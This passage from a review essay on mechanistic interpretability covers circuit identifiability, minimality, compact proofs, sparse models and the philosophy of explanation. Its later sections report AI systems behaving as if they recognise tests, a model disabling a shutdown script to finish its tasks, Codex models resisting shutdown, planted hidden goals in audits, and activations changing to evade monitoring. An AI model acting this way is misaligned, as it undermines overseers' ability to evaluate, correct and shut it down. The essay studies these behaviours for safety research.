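The average rises to 5/3, which exceeds the limit and rules out this mixture. But if every change has size 1, the last pair becomes (1, 0), the average is 4/3 again, and the mixture stays within the limit. This is why the sizes have to vary continuously. If the two concepts always changed together, both descriptions would have two nonzero entries and sparsity could not separate them.

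Language models meet these conditions only partly. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues used the last layer, where the theoretical case for linearity is strongest, but researchers usually want to understand earlier layers. A change from English to French does not seem to have a continuous range of sizes. Nobody knows how many concepts vary in ordinary text, so the experiments used an autoencoder with as many latents as the activation has dimensions.

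The results are consistent with the conditions holding in simple cases and failing in harder ones. The researchers scored methods by the correlation between latents and concept labels, where 1 is perfect. On word pairs from Gemma 2 2B with two correlated concepts, the new method scored 0.90, compared with 0.58 for a large published SAE. It scored only slightly higher than the SAE on texts about refusal (0.62 compared with 0.61) and on a test of truthfulness (0.76 compared with 0.74). A probe trained with labels reached 0.90 on refusal. The theorem concerns how activations encode the concepts behind a text, so even a perfect score would not show that the network uses the directions the method finds.

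### Three kinds of evidence about refusal

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, want interpretability researchers to state what they are trying to identify before they claim to have found it. Their proposal has three parts. The estimand is the quantity that would answer the question if one could compute it exactly. The intervention class is the set of changes researchers may make to the network. The equivalence class is the set of hypotheses they can't tell apart using those changes.

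For refusal, the estimand might be the change in how often a model refuses when we replace the activations in one layer. The intervention class would be replacements in that layer on a stated set of prompts. One hypothesis might be that the layer computes whether to refuse, and another that it passes on a result computed in an earlier layer. Both predict that the replacement changes the refusal rate, so they belong to the same equivalence class until someone also intervenes on earlier layers. The paper compares this to two iron filings, only one of them magnetized, that can be told apart with a magnet but not by looking at them or weighing them.

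The kind of question matters too. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, which has three rungs, and apply it to refusal:

| Rung | Question | A positive result supports | It does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations predict refusal? | One can decode refusal from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change the refusal rate? | Changes here affect refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the effect extends to new kinds of attack |
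| Counterfactual | On a prompt that tricked the model into complying, which change would have made it refuse? | This change would have caused refusal in this run | The same change works on other prompts |

They call counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too strong for changes to raw activations, since researchers can rerun a network on the same prompt with one activation replaced. The claim is more convincing for counterfactuals about concepts, such as what the model would have done had it represented the request as harmful. Answering that requires first knowing which change to the activations corresponds to representing a request as harmful, which is the identification problem again.

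A pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers found that roughly half could suggest more than the evidence supported. That estimate depends heavily on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which the study mapped to rungs of the ladder.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked whether papers state the assumptions their causal claims depend on. None of the ten papers in their main audit had a section on these assumptions, although six discussed some. Eight wholly or partly substituted a score such as faithfulness for an argument that the evidence identified the mechanism. A second audit found no such section in 30 papers, but this adds little because the coders read only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately and do not present the counts as estimates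 for the whole field.

They propose that a paper should

1. state in the abstract whether it makes a causal claim,
2. name the strategy that is supposed to identify the cause,
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each,
4. test each core assumption, analyse what happens if it is violated, or state which finding would count against it, and
5. discuss how the conclusions would change if it failed.

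For the indirect-object circuit, the assumptions would be that it contains every relevant pathway, that patching doesn't activate dormant pathways, and that the difference between the two names' scores captures the behaviour. Lin and Liu are a little hard on that study, since its completeness test in effect tested the first assumption, and Wang and colleagues reported that the circuit partly failed it. But readers have to work this out for themselves, which supports the case for a standard section on assumptions. Lin and Liu acknowledge that such sections could become boilerplate.

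### Why greedy search gets stuck

Researchers often assume that the circuit they found is minimal. In small networks they can sometimes prove it, but "minimal" has several meanings. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four, using their network that outputs the XOR of six nodes:

v<sub>1</sub> = B, v<sub>2</sub> = v<sub>3</sub> = A, v<sub>4</sub> = v<sub>5</sub> = A xor B, v<sub>6</sub> = 0

| A circuit is | if it works and | Example |
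|---|---|---|
| quasi-minimal | at least one part is indispensable | v<sub>1</sub> to v<sub>5</sub> |
| locally minimal | removing any single part breaks it | v<sub>1</sub>, v<sub>2</sub>, v<sub>3</sub> |
| subset-minimal | it contains no smaller working circuit | v<sub>2</sub>, v<sub>4</sub> |
| cardinally minimal | no working circuit anywhere has fewer parts | v<sub>1</sub> |

A greedy search deletes one node at a time and keeps the deletion if the output is still right. Here it can delete only v<sub>6</sub>. Deleting v<sub>2</sub> makes the output wrong because nothing then cancels v<sub>3</sub>, and deleting v<sub>3</sub>, v<sub>4</sub> or v<sub>5</sub> fails in the same way. Deleting v<sub>1</sub> leaves an output of zero. The search therefore stops at five nodes, whatever order it uses, although v<sub>1</sub> alone is enough. To get further, it would have to delete several nodes at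 once, such as v<sub>2</sub> and v<sub>3</sub>.

Greedy search does reach a subset-minimal circuit if adding parts can never make a circuit fail the test, as with Hadad and colleagues' strict test. Blocking sets give a way to find the smallest circuit of all. A blocking set is a group of parts such that every working circuit includes at least one of them. A smallest circuit is then a smallest set that includes a member of every blocking set. If the smallest blocking sets are {p, q}, {q, r} and {r, s}, no single part is in all three, but each of the pairs {q, r}, {p, r} and {q, s} includes a member of each set. This network would have three smallest circuits, so even requiring the smallest circuit of all doesn't guarantee a unique answer.

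Hadad and colleagues limited their search to blocking sets of up to three parts. This gives a lower limit on the size of the smallest circuit. In some runs, greedy search found a circuit of that size, which proves that it was as small as possible. The models were small image classifiers, and current verification tools cannot handle state-of-the-art models.

### How hard the search is

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how much computation such searches need as networks grow. They found that finding a smallest circuit is intractable, meaning that in the worst case every known method soon becomes too slow to be practical. For some basic questions about circuits, even finding a good approximation is intractable.

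A quasi-minimal circuit is much easier to find. If we add the network's parts one at a time, in any order, the circuit fails when it has none of them and works when it has all of them, so at some point adding one part must turn a failing circuit into a working one. A binary search finds such a point by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 tests for a million parts. But the resulting circuit may contain nearly the whole network, since only one of its parts has to be indispensable.

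Hardness results concern the worst case, and trained networks may be easier. Finding the smallest set that shares an element with every blocking set is a classic hard problem, yet modern solvers often solve it in practice. The results still rule out a method that is fast and exact on every network, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false.

### Compact proofs

Instead of looking for the smallest circuit, researchers can judge an explanation by how much it helps them prove about a network. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues judged explanations of the permutation networks this way. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues had introduced the approach in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), on the easier task of outputting the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. They trained 151 transformers on this task, each with one attention head and no MLP,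 and the average accuracy was 99.92%.

The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number 1 smaller. With inputs 40, 39, 39 and 39, the 40 gets about 53% of the attention and each 39 gets about 16%.

There are 64<sup>4</sup>, or nearly 17 million, possible inputs. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy and takes about 140 trillion operations. A shorter proof uses the split between attention and copying. It considers only sequences with at most three different numbers and uses them to bound the rest. This takes about 34 million operations and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3% on average. Proofs that use more of the explanation need only about 2 million operations, but the best of these guarantees 70.2%. Anyone who ranks explanations by such proofs has to decide how much guaranteed accuracy to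 give up for a shorter proof.

The guarantee drops because a proof has to cover the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out. A hundred unexplained terms of size 1 with random signs typically add up to about 10, but without information about their signs, a proof must allow for 100. In one of the short proofs, a cruder treatment of the unexplained terms lowered the guarantee to 0.0003%. Gross and colleagues see such errors, which compound from one part of a network to the next, as a key obstacle for larger models.

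### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva avoid having to choose an explanation by asking only whether two networks share one. Their method relies on the idea that a network can change in many ways without changing its algorithm:

1. Make variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit for the task.
2. Measure how well a linear map can translate the activations of one network into those of another.
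3. Check whether a network is more similar to its own variant than to the other network, and repeat this many times in both directions.

If the two networks share an interpretation, their own variants should win only about half the time. With *p* as the share of wins, the score is

congruity = 1 − |2p − 1|

which is 1 when *p* is one half and 0 when a network's own variant always wins.

They tested this on transformers that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for the task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and produced 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the score also reflects partial similarity.

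On the indirect-object task, earlier studies had found that Pythia models of different sizes use one circuit and GPT-2 models another. The scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If this holds up, researchers could study Pythia 160M and apply what they learn to Pythia 2.8B. However, models in the same family also share an architecture and training data, which could make their activations similar for other reasons. The test on ten numbers is better evidence because networks that used the same algorithm had different architectures.

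The method requires a circuit, because researchers have to know which components they can safely alter, but it does not require a description of the algorithm. For GPT-2 and Pythia, Sun and Toneva took the circuits from earlier work. If a task has several circuits, as indirect object identification seems to in GPT-2, the choice of circuit determines which variants researchers generate and could affect the score.

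### Networks with few connections

All these methods take the trained network as given. Srinivas argues in *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals* that this is the wrong starting point, because training rewards only the outputs. Any helpful structure inside the network is therefore partly an accident, and methods that depend on it are fragile. Srinivas would rather constrain training so that the internals are less arbitrary.

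In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept over many parts of the residual stream.

They then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when the rest of the model was fixed at its average. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with the same overall loss. Removing just the circuit from the sparse model severely damaged the model's performance on the task.

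The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens and treats a high average as a nested list. If this explanation is right, the model should fail on long nested lists, because the extra tokens lower the average. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, less than a single bracket among 10. The model did fail on long nested lists, and so did dense models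 of similar ability. This is stronger evidence for the explanation than the circuit's small size, because nobody had used the long lists to find the circuit.

Sparse training doesn't guarantee a unique circuit. In small Boolean networks, sparsity and uniqueness were only weakly correlated. A circuit with nine connections leaves less room for alternatives than one with hundreds, but Gao and colleagues set out to find small circuits, not to count the circuits that work. In their more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also served other purposes.

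*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. Single weights are generally hard to interpret because the same weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as equally capable dense models. Gao and colleagues have had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability, and they don't expect sparse models to reach frontier capabilities.

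To partly get around this, they train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to output a single mark instead of a double one. A similar test on colons and line breaks had a weaker effect. Each bridge is in effect a sparse autoencoder whose latents are the sparse model's activations, so it is again uncertain whether a second sparse model, trained from a different seed, would explain the dense model in the same way.

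## If several explanations fit, is there still a fact of the matter?

Suppose two incompatible explanations of a network pass every test researchers can devise. Perhaps one of them is true and nobody can tell which, or perhaps passing the tests is all it means for an explanation to be true. Philosophers have argued about the same choice in physics for over a century, and their main positions reappear in debates about neural networks.

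### Underdetermination

The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis in isolation. Every prediction also relies on assumptions about the instruments and the background theory, so a failed prediction doesn't show whether the hypothesis or one of those assumptions is wrong. Interpretability has the same problem. In the two-neuron network with rotated inputs, the first test failed because it assumed that each variable had its own neuron, not because the hypothesis about the algorithm was wrong.

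The philosopher W. V. O. Quine went further, arguing that two theories could contradict each other and still agree with all the evidence anyone could ever collect. Researchers can work on Duhem's problem by checking their assumptions separately, but more evidence would not solve Quine's.

One response comes from Bas van Fraassen, who argued in 1980 that science aims at theories that are right about everything observable, and that a scientist can accept such a theory without believing in the unobservable things it mentions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) applies this view to sparse autoencoder features, which researchers can use for prediction and control without claiming to have found the model's real concepts.

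Researchers can record every activation in a network, but they cannot directly observe which features the activations represent or which algorithm the network runs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit to explain what they could see.

### What full access gives

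Researchers can measure and change everything in a network, which nobody can do with a brain. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, take this as a reason for cautious optimism. They add that developers can build networks that are easier to study, for example by making more of the computation linear.

A small example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows how much interventions can help. An input *X* is 0 or 1. Two nodes, *A* and *B*, both copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. If we test a circuit by setting the nodes outside it to zero, *A* alone, *B* alone and the pair all give the right output. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between *A* and *B*, and no preference that treats the two nodes alike can break it. Setting single nodes to 1 does:

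| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A set to 1 | X = 0, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with both | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both nodes matches the network in every column. The explanations seemed permanently tied because we had tried too few interventions. In this example, though, we knew which interventions to try. In a large network, redundant pathways may operate only in some contexts, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats finding interventions that separate them as an open problem.

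In *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?* (2016), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers, while it ran three video games. They could record and disable every transistor. When they disabled transistors one at a time, they found some that were necessary for *Donkey Kong* but not for the other two games. A neuroscientist who found cells like this in a brain might say they were specialized for the game, but a transistor is a simple switch that does the same job whatever program is running. Even with full access to the chip, the methods found plenty of structure in the data but did not reveal how the chip processes information.

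Engineers already knew the right answer in terms of registers and adders, so there was a fact to find despite the failure. Interpretability researchers have done better on some systems with a known design. When Sutter and colleagues trained networks to use a chosen algorithm, for instance, linear alignment maps correctly distinguished it from its rival. But this shows only that a method can find an answer that somebody has built in. An ordinary trained network has no designer's diagram to check against, and it may not be as cleanly organized.

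### Realism

Realists think there is, at least if the network has learned something general. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network can succeed on new data only by picking up regularities in its training data, so its internal computations contain an implicit explanation of how it reaches its answers. They call the ideal form of this explanation the ur-explanation. It accounts for the network's behaviour in terms of the structures the network has learned, and they think the researcher's job is to extract it.

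On this view, two explanations can predict the same outputs even though only one is right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say an explanation has "explanatory faithfulness" to the extent that the intermediate values it gives for each layer match the network's activations. An account of a calculator that got every sum right but every carried digit wrong would fail this test.

They define mechanistic interpretability as the study of explanations of neural networks that are

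- model-level, meaning they explain the network itself and not a larger system that adds prompts, tools or a way of choosing tokens,
- ontic, meaning they refer to real things (an explanation in which the aether pushes a pen off a desk fails, however neat its chain of causes),
- causal-mechanistic, meaning they follow the process from cause to effect without gaps (a rod expands because its atoms vibrate more and move apart, not because metals expand when heated), and
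- falsifiable.

The second condition requires some reason to think that features are real. Ayonrinde and Jaburi base theirs on the no-miracles argument in the philosophy of science, according to which the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were far from the truth. They argue that networks predict new data so well that their representations probably correspond to things in the world. They also argue that if a researcher's explanation predicts the activations in layer after layer and holds up under intervention, it is probably close to the ur-explanation. They conclude, too, that the ur-explanation is unique.

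The argument doesn't support that last step. If success is evidence that an explanation is true, equally successful rivals have the same support, and Méloux and colleagues found thousands of successful rivals in networks that compute XOR. Success is also less surprising after a long search. Sutter and colleagues aligned an algorithm almost perfectly with an untrained model by training flexible maps between the two until they fit.

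A realist can reply that a network with four possible inputs hardly generalizes, and that matching every layer is a much stricter test than most explanations have been put through. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say the account of modular addition might pass, and concede that some others do not. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is neutral on whether there is one true algorithm, but points out that realists who want to find it need evidence that singles it out, so they have as much reason as anyone to care about identifiability.

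Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation for a person depends on that person's concepts and purposes, and on how precise the explanation has to be. This is consistent with a single ur-explanation if human explanations are summaries of it. But the only complete description researchers are sure to have is a record of every number in the computation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that this record is not a good explanation, because it is neither short nor illuminating. The record is unique, but no one has proved that an explanation short enough to be useful would be unique too.

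Even a unique explanation might be beyond human understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept alien if a model relies on it and nobody can translate it into human terms. Under their Principle of Explanatory Optimism, such concepts don't matter much. In its strong form, if the implicit explanations in an intelligence fall within some class of complexity, humans can understand everything important for that intelligence's behaviour. In the weak form, they can understand most of it. The principle assumes that people have plenty of time, good explanations and tools such as external memory.

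They write that if even the weak form is false, the field faces obstacles it can't overcome, and researchers should consider working on something else. They offer no argument for the principle and don't define the relevant class of complexity, so for now it is closer to a research question than a testable claim. Kästner and Crook are fairly confident about the underlying worry. Scientists routinely invent concepts for unfamiliar things, and the researchers who studied InceptionV1 borrowed the idea of a recurring motif from systems biology.

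### Structural realism

Structural realists are more modest and believe only in what all the successful explanations share. The position grew out of the history of physics, where theories often turn out to be wrong about what exists while their equations survive. In the 1820s, Augustin-Jean Fresnel derived how much light a surface reflects by treating light as a vibration in an elastic ether. Physicists later gave up the ether but kept his equations. Henri Poincaré concluded that science gives lasting knowledge of the relations between things, but not of the things themselves.

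Méloux and colleagues give another example from physics, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian forms of classical mechanics. Take a mass *m* on a spring of stiffness *k*, at a distance *x* from its resting point. Lagrangian mechanics describes its state by position and velocity *v*, and starts from the difference between kinetic and potential energy:

L = ½mv² − ½kx², which leads to d(mv)/dt = −kx

Hamiltonian mechanics uses position and momentum *p*, and starts from the sum of the two energies:

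H = p²/2m + ½kx², which leads to dx/dt = p/m and dp/dt = −kx

Since *p* = *mv*, both descriptions predict the same motion. No measurement of the spring will show whether velocity or momentum is more fundamental. A structural realist would say that we don't need to know, because the real content is the motion and the relations that both descriptions preserve.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* argues that identifiability results recover a class of equivalent descriptions, and that we learn whatever stays the same across the class. In an attention head, for example, a structural realist can treat the QK matrix as real and the angle between two queries as an artifact of the chosen coordinates.

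There is also a less realist way to read such results. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) contrasts structural realism, the view that science discovers structures that exist independently of us, with structural idealism, the view that people impose those structures to organize experience and make predictions. Researchers who describe features as artefacts of an architecture and a loss function are closer to structural idealism.

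Sometimes the explanations that fit have almost nothing in common. Méloux and colleagues found two XOR formulas in one network. One has the same intermediate values for (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the other has the same values for (0, 0) and (1, 1). The only information both preserve is whether the inputs differ, which is XOR itself. A structural realist who keeps only this shared information therefore has a description of the task but no algorithm. In other cases, the explanations share more. The sparse autoencoders that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on GPT-2 differed in some of the individual directions they learned, but those directions lay in roughly the same region of activation space.

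The mathematician Max Newman raised a deeper problem in 1928, in response to Bertrand Russell's version of the view. Saying only that some relations with a certain structure hold among a collection of things says almost nothing, because we can define relations that give any large enough collection whatever structure we like. Sutter and colleagues' theorem about unrestricted alignment maps is closely related to this result. The usual reply is to count only some relations, such as causal ones that don't depend on how we choose to group things. But then a structural realist has to say which groupings of activations are legitimate, and Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that causal tests alone don't settle that.

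### Pluralism

Pluralists doubt that there is a single question to answer. Williams and colleagues object to the idea, which they find in Sharkey and colleagues, of carving neural networks at their joints. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules, and none of these is the one true level of mechanism. A brain cell's firing is a single step at one level and a mechanism made of ion channels at the next level down. Williams and colleagues conclude that we should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. Someone who wants to control a model's outputs may need a different division from someone who wants to know how it generalizes.

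Kästner and Crook also tie explanation to people's interests. They call a system opaque to someone who doesn't know about the elements that matter for that person's goals, so the same network can be opaque to one person but not another. But they want the partial explanations to fit together into an account of how the whole system works. One of their examples is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A tool that highlights the important part of the image would highlight the label, but it wouldn't explain why the label affected the classification more than the fruit did. Researchers explained the error by finding neurons in the model that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name.

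Many apparent conflicts disappear on this view. "It adds modulo 113" and "it adds angles on five circles" are both true of the same transformer, at two of Marr's levels. But Méloux and colleagues designed their experiments to rule out this way of reconciling explanations. They fixed the behaviour to explain and the way of simplifying it, and still found incompatible explanations.

A pluralist might answer that the goal was still too vague, since each successful mapping is right about its own group of neurons. This is fair, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know which algorithm the network runs. Asking fewer questions doesn't help either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that an explanation that perfectly answers every question on a list still does so when the list is shortened. When exact explanations exist, shortening the list therefore cannot reduce their number.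 Reducing it requires asking more questions, as in the network with two copying nodes.

The dispute about permutations is another reason to be cautious about pluralism. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues looked for a more exact account than the matrix and coset accounts, and found one that explained both. A pluralist could have accepted the original two as useful perspectives and not looked further. Pluralism is more convincing after researchers have searched for a common explanation and failed to find one.

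### Scepticism

Some sceptics think the search for mechanisms may be the wrong project. They start from multiple realizability, an idea from the philosophy of mind. If humans and octopuses both feel pain but have very different nervous systems, then pain can't be identical to one particular state of the human brain. They argue that a network may likewise be able to produce one behaviour through many different activations and pathways. Knowing which components produced it last time might then be little help in predicting which will produce it next time.

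Several findings fit this picture. Other components often take over for an ablated attention head, and GPT-2 small has two circuits for the indirect-object task that share only 4% of their connections. The sceptical argument also relies on experiments in which models kept their behaviour while their activations changed enough to evade monitoring. The causal-mechanistic approach assumes that we can divide a system into parts and work out its behaviour from them. If the parts that matter keep changing, the approach may not provide the prediction and control people want from it.

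This doesn't show that there is no mechanism to find. Pendulum clocks and quartz clocks both keep time, and each has a mechanism. If a network has a backup for some component, a good explanation can include the backup and the conditions under which it takes over, as Wang and colleagues tried to do for the indirect-object circuit. In a large model, the list of backups and conditions might be too long to find or use. That is a serious practical worry, but it doesn't affect whether the explanation is true.

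Philosophers of mind mostly used multiple realizability to defend explanations at a higher level. If pain has many physical realizations, psychologists can study what those realizations have in common. By the same reasoning, researchers studying networks would look for a more abstract algorithm, such as the procedure that the Clock and Pizza algorithms share in modular addition. This works only if the different algorithms have enough in common to be worth describing.

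Kästner and Crook expect that there will be a fact of the matter. They cite Cao and Yamins's contravariance principle, which implies that systems able to perform complex tasks efficiently should come to work in similar ways, because a hard task has fewer good solutions than an easy one. Méloux and colleagues' results offer some support, since networks with more tasks had fewer explanations per function. However, wider networks had far more. Larger language models have harder tasks and more capacity, so we can't tell from these experiments whether their mechanisms will be easier or harder to pin down.

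## Which uses of interpretability need a unique explanation?

People who use interpretability in practice seldom need to know which algorithm a network runs. They want to change a behaviour, catch a dangerous request, or find out why a model did something it shouldn't have. When several explanations fit the evidence, the choice between them matters to these users only if it changes the answer to their question.

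### Steering a model that recognizes tests

In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains that the model had become much better at noticing tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. A team at Anthropic led by Jack Lindsey therefore took the difference in activations between two prompts, roughly "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user". Subtracting that difference while the model ran raised the rate of misaligned behaviour to about 8%.

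Subtracting the vector worked without anyone needing to know how the model recognizes a test, and any other direction with the same effect would have changed the behaviour just as well. But the team also wanted to measure how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. That is harder, because the vector might have contained concepts related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Google DeepMind doubts that this happened but calls it an important possibility to check. It also reports that several steering vectors stopped the model from talking about tests without making it more likely to blackmail anyone. The vectors are interchangeable for suppressing the talk, but they give conflicting evidence about the true rate of misalignment.

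### Sparse autoencoders on practical tasks

Detecting a known kind of request is a simpler goal. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same Google DeepMind team, tested whether SAEs help with it. They expected that a classifier using only a few readable latents would ignore accidental patterns in its training data and so beat an ordinary linear probe on unfamiliar prompts.

The classifiers were trained on about 4,000 prompts to a chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Some harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, which are additions meant to make a model comply. In others, an instruction such as "How many words are in the following text" made the request harmless. The 3,850 test prompts came from other datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless instructions absent from the training data.

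The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A single SAE latent could not fit the training data. About 20 latents could, and they also worked on other prompts of the same kind, but they did clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues suggest, among other possible reasons, that the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, so that the probe combines many concepts, or that it may have one that the SAE failed to learn. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse than one trained on the original activations, so the SAE had lost relevant information, but this could happen in either case. The team also finds it unclear whether models have a set of "true concepts" at all. The experiment can't answer that, and the probe detects harmful requests whatever the answer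 is.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached a similar conclusion after finding that simple baselines could match the SAEs' apparent advantages on a wider set of probing tasks. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* adds that reconstruction error, which SAE researchers had worked hard to reduce, may be a poor guide to an SAE's usefulness.

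SAEs seem better at suggesting hypotheses. Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, describes them as good at this when researchers don't know what they are looking for, and worse than simple methods when they do. For example, Smith and colleagues learned from SAE latents that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in a bracket. The team corrected this before the comparison, which may have helped the linear probe. Suggesting hypotheses doesn't require a unique set of features either, because if two SAEs trained from different seeds suggest different hypotheses, researchers can test them all.

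### Finding the cause of an incident

Suppose a model puts a serious security flaw into code that monitors other models. The model might be sabotaging the monitoring, or it might be confused. Nanda argues that nobody will respond properly to such an incident unless researchers can make a rigorous case for what happened and why.

Google DeepMind describes an investigation of this kind. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems in a computer terminal, and was warned in its instructions of a shutdown before it could finish them all. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked in the prompt to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation, but the model's written reasoning suggested that it saw a conflict between finishing the problems and complying with the shutdown, and sometimes put the problems first. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown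 took absolute precedence, the model always complied.

A model with a strong drive to keep running would have had the same reason to resist after this change, so the result is good evidence against such a drive. It is weaker evidence against a mild preference for staying on, which a clear order might override. The result also may not hold for other models, since the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resist under the clearer instruction. Google DeepMind speculates that models specialized for coding may treat the script as a puzzle.

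The investigation didn't use activations. Many different circuits could have produced the same confusion, and a clearer prompt would be the right remedy for all of them. An investigation like this only has to distinguish causes that call for different responses. Its main weakness is that it can rule out only the causes somebody has thought of.

Researchers need internal evidence when a model's output leaves out information they need. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model, one to describe an activation in words and the other to rebuild the activation from the description. They reward both for accurate reconstruction. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed, without saying so,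 that it was being tested.

The reward doesn't require the descriptions to be true, so the two copies could in principle converge on wording that reconstructs the activation just as well but misleads a human reader. The most important part of the evidence is therefore that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their cases with independent methods, including other interpretability techniques and changes to the prompts.

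### Showing that a model has no hidden aim

Nanda recalls that interpretability researchers once hoped to reverse-engineer a model completely enough to be sure it contained no deception. Ruling out deception is much harder than explaining one incident, because the claim covers every mechanism in the model, including any that no test has activated.

Current audits test the opposite ability, finding an aim that is there. One team trains a model to have a hidden goal, and another team that doesn't know the goal tries to discover it. Google DeepMind praises one such exercise but points out that the investigators had a dataset with some obviously suspicious training documents, so some of the successful methods amounted to a sophisticated text search. The more recent work by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues partly answers this objection. AI agents given their activation descriptions beat the baselines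 at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without seeing its training data.

A good record on planted aims still gives only indirect support to a claim that a model has none. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden aim, and an audit finds 90% of planted aims and never raises a false alarm. If it finds naturally occurring aims equally often, the chance that a model has one after a clean audit is

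(0.1 · 0.1) / (0.1 · 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1%

If it finds only half of the natural ones, the chance is 5.3%. Experiments with planted aims can't tell us which figure is right.

Unlearning can lead developers to conclude mistakenly that knowledge is absent from a model. They use it to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, and they usually judge it by whether the model then answers questions wrongly. Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of several models that had gone through unlearning for cybersecurity with those of the original models. They found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

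Even the claim that a network has no hidden aim doesn't require a unique explanation. Two complete explanations could divide the network up differently and both imply that no part of it serves such an aim. Completeness is harder to achieve. Google DeepMind's view is that networks have some readable structure, which accounts for the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics. The readable structure may be enough to explain an incident, but a hidden aim could depend on the tail. An alternative is to prove a limit on what the unexplained part can do. Gross and colleagues did this for small transformers without needing a unique explanation, but they could state exactly what counted as a correct output, and nobody has an equally exact definition of a hidden aim.

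### Two laboratories change their priorities

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had given up full reverse-engineering as its main goal. In its post, the team wrote that it was disappointed with the progress of such work, both its own and others'. SAEs still left substantial errors, self-repair made ablations hard to interpret, and most methods worked poorly on models that reason at length and use tools. The team had also spent much of 2024 improving SAEs by measures that were weak evidence of their usefulness. Meanwhile, models had begun to show behaviour that researchers could previously only theorize about, such as recognizing when they were being tested.

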